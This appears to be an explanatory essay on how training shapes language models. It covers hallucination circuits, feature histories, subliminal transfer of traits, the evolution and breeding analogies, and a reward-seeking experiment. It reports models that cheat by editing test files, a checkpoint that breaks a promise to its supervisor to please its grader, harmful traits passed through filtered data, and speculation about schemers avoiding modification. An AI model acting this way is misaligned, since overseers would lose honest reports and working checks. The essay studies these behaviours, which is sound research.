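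When Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked it the question as a user of the assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further.

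For Michael Jordan, a second group of features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppresses the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of these "known answer" features. When they turned them up on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they turned them down on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

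Next the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active on this question and suppressed the refusal. Turning them down far enough made the model refuse. It also refused, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. It seems that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to the model to switch off the refusal, even though the model had not learned which papers he wrote.

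Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already used a different method to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. But the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

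### What each explanation predicts

The training account predicts which kinds of question a model is likely to answer falsely and what would happen if developers changed the grading. Its proof doesn't depend on the transformer design or on next-word prediction, so it should hold for future architectures that learn to match the distribution of their training text. For the same reason, it can't identify which parts of a model produce a false answer or predict what disabling them would do.

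The model declined to answer about Batson but invented an answer about Karpathy, because its refusals depended on whether the name was familiar. Rarity alone also fails to explain this result. Karpathy's name must be far more common in the training data than Batson's, so we might expect more false answers about Batson. The theorem applies to models that have only had pre-training, and explaining what fine-tuning added requires the circuit.

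The circuit account predicts what the model will do on a given prompt if someone turns a feature up or down, but it gives no rate of hallucination and no reason to expect the same circuit in another company's model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pre-training rewards plausible guesses and that fine-tuning teaches the assistant to refrain from guessing. They base this selection explanation on general knowledge of training, not on the circuit.

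Kalai and colleagues write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default. Anthropic must have used some training that favoured admitting ignorance, even if popular tests don't reward it. The grading argument is better read as describing a pressure on developers, which some resist, than as describing every model.

The accounts are most useful together, because they then predict that a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life should be especially risky. The detail is rare in the training data, but the name is familiar enough to suppress a refusal. Neither paper tests this prediction directly, though doing so would be easy.

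### Interpretability creationism

Most interpretability research examines finished models and explains their parts without asking how they developed. Naomi Saphra calls this "interpretability creationism" in an essay in The Gradient. She compares it with a belief held in Europe for centuries, that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was showing Christian hospitality to a guest. The cuckoo is exploiting its host, but people can recognise this only by studying the history of the relationship.

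Saphra warns against "just-so stories", named after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. A researcher finds a neat pattern inside a model, thinks of a purpose for it and stops there. For example, words that are close together in a sentence's grammar may have similar activations. The model may represent grammar, or the similarity may arise just because words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Checkpoints saved during training can help to decide between these explanations. Some models learn short-range links first, and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of familiar short phrases, which makes Saphra more confident that these models build up grammar in layers.

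In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way. Researchers may find a neuron that is active when a model is about to write French, and find that raising its activity produces more French. This helps explain how the model works, but not why it came to have such a neuron, and knowing why matters for predicting what the model will do in future.

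She also doubts that switching off a neuron in a finished model settles even the "how" question. The model may become bad at French because the neuron interacts with many other parts. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time in training. Saphra and her colleagues found that in a language model that fills in missing words, an internal structure formed immediately before the model improved quickly on difficult points of grammar. In her other example, the groups of BERT models described earlier, checkpoints showed that the worse models were not just slow learners.

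### Leftovers and by-products

A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, the remnant of a tail. Saphra's main example is the selective neuron, which responds strongly to images of one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. A cat-selective neuron seems to be something the network needs to recognise cats.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020). They gave each neuron a selectivity score that compared its average activity for its favourite class with its average for the other classes. Then they added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's test accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another network, they cut selectivity to two fifths of its usual level without losing accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

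The networks did not need highly selective neurons, but that doesn't explain why they had them. Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied how these neurons develop in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). In a network trained on a million photographs, selective neurons appeared in the first few passes through the data, then declined without quite disappearing. Suppressing them late in training did little harm, but suppressing them early damaged the final network. The neurons that remain therefore seem to be left over from something that was useful early in training. Had the researchers only tested late suppression, they could easily have concluded that the neurons were never useful.

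Other structures may never have been useful. In a 1979 paper, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin described the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces left whenever a dome rests on rounded arches. Mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted spaces of that shape. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing animals into separate traits, inventing a use for each one, and inventing another if the first turned out to be wrong. Their target was close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "empirical" adaptationism, the view that natural selection is a sufficient explanation of most traits.

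A by-product, in this sense, is a trait that training produced but did not favour for its own sake. In Sober's standard example, evolution favoured hearts because they pump blood, and the noise they make is a by-product. The distinction helps predict the effects of further training. If a developer changes the reward so that a useful trait no longer increases it, further training will tend to remove that trait. A by-product will probably last as long as whatever produces it.

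### Following features through training

Researchers can now follow individual features from one checkpoint to the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for the Pythia language models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints of each. They trained a second network, called a crosscoder, to describe the activations of 32 checkpoints using one shared list of features. A feature's strength is near zero at any checkpoint where it is absent, so its strength over time shows when it appears and whether it later disappears.

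Some features were present in the random starting weights, dropped suddenly around step 128 of 143,000, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token generally arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue a repeated sequence arose mostly after step 10,000. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31.

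Ge and colleagues also tested what the features did in tasks such as subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" appeared later, and different ones mattered most at different points in training. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance on such tasks. This is good evidence that the features matter for the tasks, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent produced these features rather than others.

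Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They followed features through seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and found about 50 in each model that were stable for most of training. They call these features carriers, and propose that they are selected in the first 1 percent of training and that the rest of training adjusts the network around them. In the smaller model, removing all 51 carriers raised the loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of features that were just as broad but less persistent raised it by 0.57, and removing narrow features made no difference.

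The uncertainty ranges for the 0.90 and the 0.57 overlap, although the gap is clear in the larger model. Nearly all the damage came from 19 carriers that mostly respond to text such as unreadable characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Removing the 32 carriers with clear meanings had almost no effect. Stecher and colleagues also used data from step 1,000 to rank features by how likely they were to become carriers. A future carrier outranked another feature about 80 percent of the time, but only four of the 37 highest-ranked features were carriers.

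One of Stecher and colleagues' own tests also counts against the idea that the first 1 percent of training settles the matter. They reset each carrier's direction, which determines how the carrier affects the model's predictions, to what it was at step 1,000 and left everything else as it was at the end of training. This raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the carriers. What the carriers respond to may be fixed early, but much of their usefulness comes from the rest of training. They describe their evidence as correlational.

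Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, come closest to a tested selection explanation of single features. They ask why a model trained only to predict the next token learns things that don't help with the next token. The gradient is a sum, and they show that for any position in a text it splits exactly into three parts:

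- **Direct.** The activations at this position help to predict the next token.
- **Pre-cached.** The activations at this position help to predict later tokens, because attention can look back at them.
- **Shared.** The same weights work at every position, so training that improves predictions elsewhere also changes what the model computes here.

A feature that comes only from the shared part is a kind of spandrel at that position. The model computes it there because the feature is useful elsewhere, where the model uses the same weights.

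Rofin and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The legal next moves depend on the position of the pieces, but at any given moment some squares don't affect them. The model tracks those squares too, though less accurately. To find out why, the researchers retrained it from the same seed with the data in the same order. At each step they measured how far each part of the gradient pushed the model towards its final representation of a square. Positive numbers in the table are pushes towards that representation, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

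| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part accounts for the better tracking of squares that matter now. The model learns about the other squares mainly because the weights are shared, and partly because those squares will matter later.

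Rofin and colleagues also trained a small model on children's stories with the pre-cached part blocked. Its loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary model, but it learned simple grammar about as well. In the ordinary model, pre-caching started the learning of a feature that records how far into the story a word is.

All this requires retraining the model from scratch, which is too expensive for a large one. For Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion parameters, they could only remove features from the finished model and compare the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features with extreme ratios between the two effects were more often about programming and formal text. They point out that this describes the model near the end of training, not how it got there.

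### Limits of training histories

Saphra's complaint about just-so stories also applies to explanations based on training history. A feature may appear just before an ability does because both depend on something else. The explanations of the selective neurons and the Othello squares are convincing because researchers changed the training and observed the effect, or measured each part of the gradient separately. When researchers have only a series of checkpoints, their explanation is better informed but still untested.

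The material is also scarce, since few developers of large models release their checkpoints as Pythia's did.

Even a complete record of training may not show a reader what caused a trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a trait that passed from one model to another through data that had no visible connection with it. Searching such data for examples that reward the trait, which is a natural way to explain it, might not reveal the cause.

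Researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction about owls, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked in various ways for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not change in this way.

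Students also acquired unpleasant traits. One teacher, trained on insecure computer code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1 percent for the comparison students.

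Numbers from a teacher built on one model generally had no effect on students built on a different one. The exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share the same initial weights, according to an OpenAI developer. This pattern counts against the idea that the numbers contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model could have learned such a message.

A model with three weights, all starting at 1, can show how this might happen. Its "owl" output is w1 × w2 and its "number" output is w1 × w3. Training the teacher to increase its owl output to 2.25 moves w1 and w2 to 1.5, which also raises its number output to 1.5. A student that starts from the same weights is then trained to copy only the teacher's number output. This moves its w1 and w3 to about 1.22, so its owl output also rises from 1 to about 1.22.

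Suppose another student starts with w1 and w3 at −1 and w2 at 1. Its number output is also 1, and it learns to produce 1.5 just as well, but its w1 and w3 go to −1.22, which lowers its owl output from −1 to −1.22. The same training data pushed the two students' owl outputs in opposite directions.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for small steps, where the student and teacher start from the same weights. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and g the gradient of some output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·Δ. Training the student to copy it moves the student's weights in the direction (g·Δ) × g. The part of that movement along Δ is proportional to (g·Δ)², which can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever outputs it copies. In another experiment, a small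 network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by copying a teacher's outputs on images of random noise, even though those outputs did not represent digits. It did not learn to do this from a teacher with different starting weights.

The students' preference for owls is a by-product of training, since the loss rewarded only the right numbers. Neither a person nor a filter searching the students' training data would find any examples about owls. When the researchers put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model didn't pick up the preference. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which model wrote the data, what that model was like, and whether it shared its starting weights with the student.

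## The analogy with natural selection

Biologists' questions about a trait's history apply fairly well to trained models. Many writers on AI go further and compare training with natural selection, though for different reasons.

Some people use the analogy only to convey that nobody designed the result. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in a 2023 television interview that designing a learning algorithm is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. Used this way, the comparison means the same as "grown, not built", and hardly anyone disputes it. Saphra uses the analogy to recommend that researchers study how a model developed. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to predict what AI systems will want, and that use has drawn most of the criticism.

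A goal, in this debate, is roughly whatever a system's choices keep steering towards when its circumstances change.

### The argument from birth control

It is natural to expect that developers who keep rewarding friendly answers will end up with a friendly AI. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains, chapter 4 of the book uses evolution as a warning against this thought. The chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and its argument goes roughly like this:

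1. Natural selection favoured genes that helped their carriers, and their carriers' relatives, to reproduce. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans did not come to want inclusive genetic fitness. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sweet food and sex. Once they had the technology, they invented sweeteners without calories and sex without pregnancy.
3. Gradient descent is like natural selection in the way that matters, since each adjusts the inner parts of a system until its outward behaviour meets some test.
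4. A trained AI will therefore want things that went along with a good score in training, and once it has new options it will pursue them in ways that would not have scored well.

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares used food as an example. Enjoying sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it stopped doing so when people invented fast food and Oreos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

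The book also argues that some mismatches will be hard to spot or repair, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time, changed itself or built other AIs. It accepts that the danger would be smaller if every mismatch showed up early and were easy to fix. Human evolution is mainly evidence that mismatches happen, so the claims about spotting and fixing them need separate support.

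Soares used a related example in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, his short reply to Pope and Belrose, who had argued that current training methods already work well. He compared this to saying that squirrels, which evolution "trained" to reproduce, are doing very well at it, so who knows whether they would invent birth control if they could. Squirrels can't invent birth control, so the fact that they haven't is no real evidence about what much cleverer squirrels would do.

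He is right that an animal's behaviour before it has an option is weak evidence of what it would do with that option. The example also shows why his prediction is hard to test, since it is consistent with any amount of good behaviour from a system without the relevant options. But some mismatches appear without any increase in intelligence. The one in the coin game appeared as soon as researchers moved the coin.

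### Did evolution fail with humans?

Some critics deny that humans have failed by evolution's standard. There are about eight billion people, far more than when everyone hunted and gathered. The interests that distract people from having children also led them to invent farming, medicine and industry, so a species that cared more about reproduction might have ended up with fewer members. Most people also want there to be future people who resemble them.

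Population size is a poor measure of what selection favours, because selection depends on how well some variants do compared with others. A person who could raise six children but chooses to have one does badly by that standard, however many people there are. Humans in general do much better than chance by the same standard, but much worse than they could.

Part of the trouble with the analogy is that people describe loosely what natural selection favours. It favours heritable traits that spread through offspring. If it favoured copies of a molecule, animals could easily raise their fitness by packing extra DNA into every cell, which they don't do. This weakens an example in Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, in which the pessimist Doomimir argues with the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir says that people who could move their minds onto computers would see no reason to keep their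 DNA. They would be giving up a molecule, but they might still be passing on their traits.

Simplicia's better reply is that "fitness" is just a name for whatever got selected. In a pedantic sense, a farmer who breeds cows for milk is breeding them for fitness, because the cows that give the most milk leave the most calves, but we usually just say the farmer is breeding for milk. If we describe nature the same way, we should say that selection favoured people who mated, hunted, gathered, made allies and avoided disease. By that description, humans turned out to want much of what evolution selected for.

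How badly evolution "failed" therefore depends on how we describe the criterion, and evolution has no intentions that could settle which description is right. The argument still works with the weaker claim that selection for reproduction did not make most people value reproduction above everything else, which few people in the debate would dispute.

Natural selection could hardly have produced brains that aimed at spreading genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene before the nineteenth century. A language model, by contrast, learns from text full of descriptions of what people value. Soares doesn't find this reassuring. He writes that an AI will obviously be able to work out what humans want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope answered that he and Belrose had been making a claim about caring too. They think a network can easily learn human values and base its decisions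 on them, so an AI would come to share those values before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation.

### What corresponds to evolution?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the claim that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did, and that the methods for keeping them safe will then fail. Pope's main objection is that evolution and AI training get their results from different causes.

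Pope attributes the human jump to the way evolution discards learning. A brain learns for a lifetime, then death erases what it learned, and evolution makes one small change to the genes. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, progress became about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't train a network for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the code and start again, so they have no comparable loss of learning to eliminate.

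Pope imagines a car company that fits landmines instead of hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can learn nothing from this because they don't use landmines. He thinks AI could improve very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research, but he sees no reason to expect that improvement to follow the human pattern.

Pope makes a similar objection to the argument about goals. The birth control story treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, but people keep learning all their lives from rewards and prediction errors. Someone alive today is therefore more like a new copy of the system trained on different data than a finished model given unfamiliar inputs. For example, people today like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding.

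Byrnes worries much more than Pope about AI, but he also rejects evolution as a model of how people will build it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-like abilities), he compares the genome to the code that trains a game-playing agent. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained agent. Engineers write the code, which Byrnes calls "intelligent design, not evolution", so they take evolution's place in the comparison.

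Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, prefers the opposite arrangement, in which training corresponds to evolution and learning from a prompt corresponds to lifetime learning. He points out that, under some assumptions, evolution moves traits along the gradient of fitness, much as random mutation can imitate gradient descent. Each arrangement has some merit, and the table compares training with both evolution and lifetime learning.

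| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which then help to build a brain | Connections in the brain | Parameters |
| How often | Once a generation | About twice a second, on Pope's estimate | About 420,000 updates in pre-training, for Instella-MoE |
| Where the feedback comes from | How many offspring survive | Rewards and errors in prediction | Errors in predicting the next token, then scores for whole answers |
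| What happens afterwards | The brain goes on learning | Learning continues until death | The parameters usually stay fixed |

On the first and third rows, training looks more like lifetime learning than evolution, because it adjusts the network that does the thinking and uses detailed feedback. On the last row, it resembles neither very closely. Pope thinks lifetime learning is the more informative comparison, but only because evolution is such a poor one.

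The lifetime comparison doesn't remove the worry about goals. Suppose an engineer had designed the human reward system for life on the savannah. She might sensibly have made sugar pleasant and injury painful, and encouraged people to explore their surroundings. She would still have been surprised to see them drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds on a screen and taking drugs to reduce the appetite she had given them, because she couldn't foresee what they would learn to like in surroundings she had never imagined. But if she could have watched people as they learned, she might have noticed the problem with sugar and adjusted the reward. Pope notes that developers can intervene when a model is learning the wrong thing, whereas evolution does not correct a person's learning as it happens.

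### How much feedback?

Developers also supply far more feedback than natural selection does. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia attributes the odd collection of human desires to how little guidance evolution gave. When the only feedback is how common each gene becomes, the resulting drives depend on many accidents of the environment. Pre-training, by contrast, gives a model feedback on each token of its training text. Simplicia says "we trained for X and got X" because she thinks the simplest function that predicts web text is probably just a predictor of web text, with no hidden aims.

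Doomimir replies that developers then immediately put the predictor through reinforcement learning. Simplicia thinks this is a small adjustment, because most of the model's abilities come from copying human text and a penalty often keeps the model close to the original predictor. This was a fair description of the first chatbots, but it is less reassuring now that developers use much more reinforcement learning.

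Soares expects feedback to become less useful as AIs take on larger tasks. A friend suggested that people might not be able to judge an AI's overall plans as closely as its individual answers. Soares agreed and added that more abstract feedback does less to tie the AI's motives to what people hoped for. He imagined an AI trained with extensive feedback to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might copy his thinking perfectly and use it to conclude that it is not a human, that strangers are trying to use it, and that it should work out its own motives before helping them.

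Yudkowsky and Soares also think one difference between gradient descent and natural selection makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online material, they point out that all inherited information had to fit into about three billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, and that evolution could add only a handful of bits per generation. (Instella-MoE's 16 billion parameters take up more than 40 times as much space at two bytes each.) The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, and our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to lie safely. A simple way to make people seem honest was to make some of them care about honesty. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, so it has less need of this shortcut. They think a model can learn to predict what friendly people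 say without being friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

This seems a reasonable guess about how people came to be sincerely honest, and it explains why a lot of feedback on a model's words might not produce the motives behind them. But it also weakens the precedent, because the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less we can infer from the human case about what training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological analogies, and doubt that evolution would produce the same results if it started again from jellyfish.

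### What a single precedent can support

Doomimir concedes that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but says the differences don't affect his conclusion. Human evolution is our only example of an optimising process that produced a general intelligence, and what people want bears little resemblance to what it selected for.

Whether the differences between natural selection and training matter depends on the conclusion drawn from the analogy. They hardly matter if the conclusion is that training a system on some criterion doesn't guarantee that the system will value it, because humans are a counterexample however they came about, and one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee.

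If the argument is meant to show that powerful AI will probably diverge in this way, it is a forecast from one case, and the differences that Pope and Byrnes describe matter a great deal. We can't infer from human evolution whether such goals would arise in one training run in a hundred or in ninety-nine. We also can't infer how they would form in a network, because in humans they formed through genes that build a brain, which then learns for itself.

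The divergence may also have been more predictable than the pessimists suggest. Simplicia thinks that aliens watching our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of the frequency of their genes. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could. He says they could also predict what today's language models will end up caring about, and that it won't be helpfulness or honesty. It is not obvious how to settle this by thinking harder about evolution. (The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that breeding is a closer comparison, which the next section considers.)

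### Reward is not the optimization target

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, gives one of the clearest statements of what the two sides have in common. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* criticises a different prediction, that reinforcement learning will produce AIs that care mainly about reward and will seize control of whatever supplies it. He calls such an AI a reward optimizer. If pizza earned it reward, it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

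Turner argues that a reinforcement learning update strengthens the computations at work just before the reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations just before each press are presumably about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot might later understand that the button changes its own network. But nothing has strengthened a habit of acting to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to grab the button.

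Turner points out that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Turner therefore rejects the common argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get high reward, writing that "this argument can't possibly imply" such a result. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always goes along with reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a door, and the door is the only red object in the training rooms, then aiming for doors, red things or reward would earn full marks, and the rewards alone give no reason to favour one of these aims over the others.

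Turner, who credits many conversations with Pope for the insight, uses the same example as Yudkowsky and Soares and draws the same lesson, that a selection criterion does not automatically become a goal. He wants researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and to study which rewards build good habits of thought, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can do this reliably enough. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* gives a more cautious version of the shared point, that current reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward.

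Turner limited his argument to common methods in which the agent learns to act directly, without using a model of its rewards to plan ahead. He accepted that an agent might also have weaker values around reward, and he has since found a gap in the argument. In 2022 he asked why an untrained agent would think "putting rubbish away will lead to reward" any more than "putting rubbish away will lead to the wall being blue". In a 2025 note he writes that he had not understood how pre-training could make the first thought available early. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may well already have thoughts about them that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He adds that experiments would have to show whether this happens.

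### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published such an experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers changed these beliefs because observation alone is not enough to measure reward-seeking. A model that aims to please its grader and one that does what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

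The researchers first fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what a grader preferred. Stating these preferences in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could treat the claim as false or detect that it was a test. The documents described only the grader's preferences, not how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

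Changing one belief at a time failed. If a model reads that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, and starts to write them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like them too. So the researchers gave the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another learned the reverse:

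grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers also ran the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in place of users, and with two other coding-style choices.

To check the method, three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b were trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the largest preferences matched the training in every case. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

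A second check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming problems until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap on the comprehensions question from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit test files.

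Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over users, leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Preferences among those three changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

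The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and can then finish its task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

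| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

A grader that rewarded finishing about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and raised them nearly 70-fold at the late one. The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so the new beliefs mainly made it honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. In one transcript, the late model recalled that leadership treats lying as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would still run its tests, made the promise and broke it. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a late checkpoint that was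 asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after a stray note suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the model had not learned the documents' contents. But flaws in the documents can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, because the researchers used the same documents for every checkpoint.

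The late checkpoint often put the grader's approval above the stated wishes of its developers, which counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. His 2025 note suggests how training might have produced this behaviour. His logical point that a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward still holds, and Højmark and colleagues cite him for it. This is why they needed a special test.

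The results support the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter better than they support its analogy with natural selection. The developers wanted honesty and did not reliably get it, which fits the title. In the birth control story, however, humans lost track of what evolution selected for, whereas the late checkpoint closely tracked its selection criterion, the grader's approval, and pursued it at the expense of what people wanted. A human who had turned out like this would care about having descendants and would see sperm banks as a way to have more of them.

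The method is somewhat encouraging for Pope because it studies an AI directly and revealed the problem in checkpoints from partway through training. The trend is some evidence against the view that plentiful feedback keeps a model's motives close to its developers' intentions, because in this run the model sided with its grader more as training went on.

The experiment does not show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake, because a schemer that sought approval only to avoid modification would produce the same gap. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction could still be true of such a model. Researchers would be in the same position as someone watching Soares's squirrels, because the model's other aim might become visible only once no grader could affect it.

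## The analogy with selective breeding

A language model's developers choose its training data and decide what to reward, much as a breeder decides which animals have offspring, looks at the results and can change the plan. Natural selection had no one in this role. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and wild grasses into wheat thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. Geneticists later worked out a theory that predicts the results of breeding without describing any individual gene.

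### The breeder's equation

Suppose the adult sheep in a flock weigh 60 kilograms on average, and a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that average 64. The breeder's equation predicts how heavy their lambs will grow:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average weight is above the flock's, here 4 kilograms. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average will be above that same flock average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in weight that comes from gene effects that parents reliably pass on. If h² is 0.25, R is 1 kilogram, and the lambs should grow to an average of 61 kilograms.

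The other 3 kilograms disappear because the parents were heavy partly for reasons that lambs don't inherit. Some had grazed on better grass or escaped an illness, and some had lucky combinations of genes, which reproduction breaks up.

The farmer can estimate heritability by weighing the sheep. If last year's parents were 4 kilograms above average and their lambs grew up to be 1 kilogram above it, h² is about 0.25, and the farmer can use that figure to predict the next generation. However, Houchmandzadeh (2013) notes in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that the equation relies heavily on the parents' genetic values following a normal distribution, and nobody can observe those values directly. He derives another equation that works for any distribution, provided that the breeder's preference follows a bell curve centred on some ideal value.

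### Correlated responses

Selecting on one trait usually changes others too, which geneticists call a correlated response. To predict it, they use another form of the equation, which *Quantitative Genetic Modeling of the Parental Care Hypothesis* sets beside the first one:

Δz = V_A × β

Here Δz is the change in the average, the same quantity as R. V_A is the part of the trait's variance due to heritable gene effects. The selection gradient, β, measures how strongly an animal's breeding success depends on the trait. If the variance of weight in the flock is 16, V_A is a quarter of that, or 4, and β is S divided by the variance, or 0.25, so the change is again 1 kilogram.

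For several traits at once the formula becomes Δz = Gβ, which is known as Lande's equation. Now Δz and β are lists with one entry per trait, and G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Researchers can estimate G from measurements and family trees, as *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* explains. Suppose the farmer also gives each sheep a score for how well it walks, and the genes that add weight tend to go with weaker legs:

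| G | Weight | Walking score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | −1 |
| Walking score | −1 | 1 |

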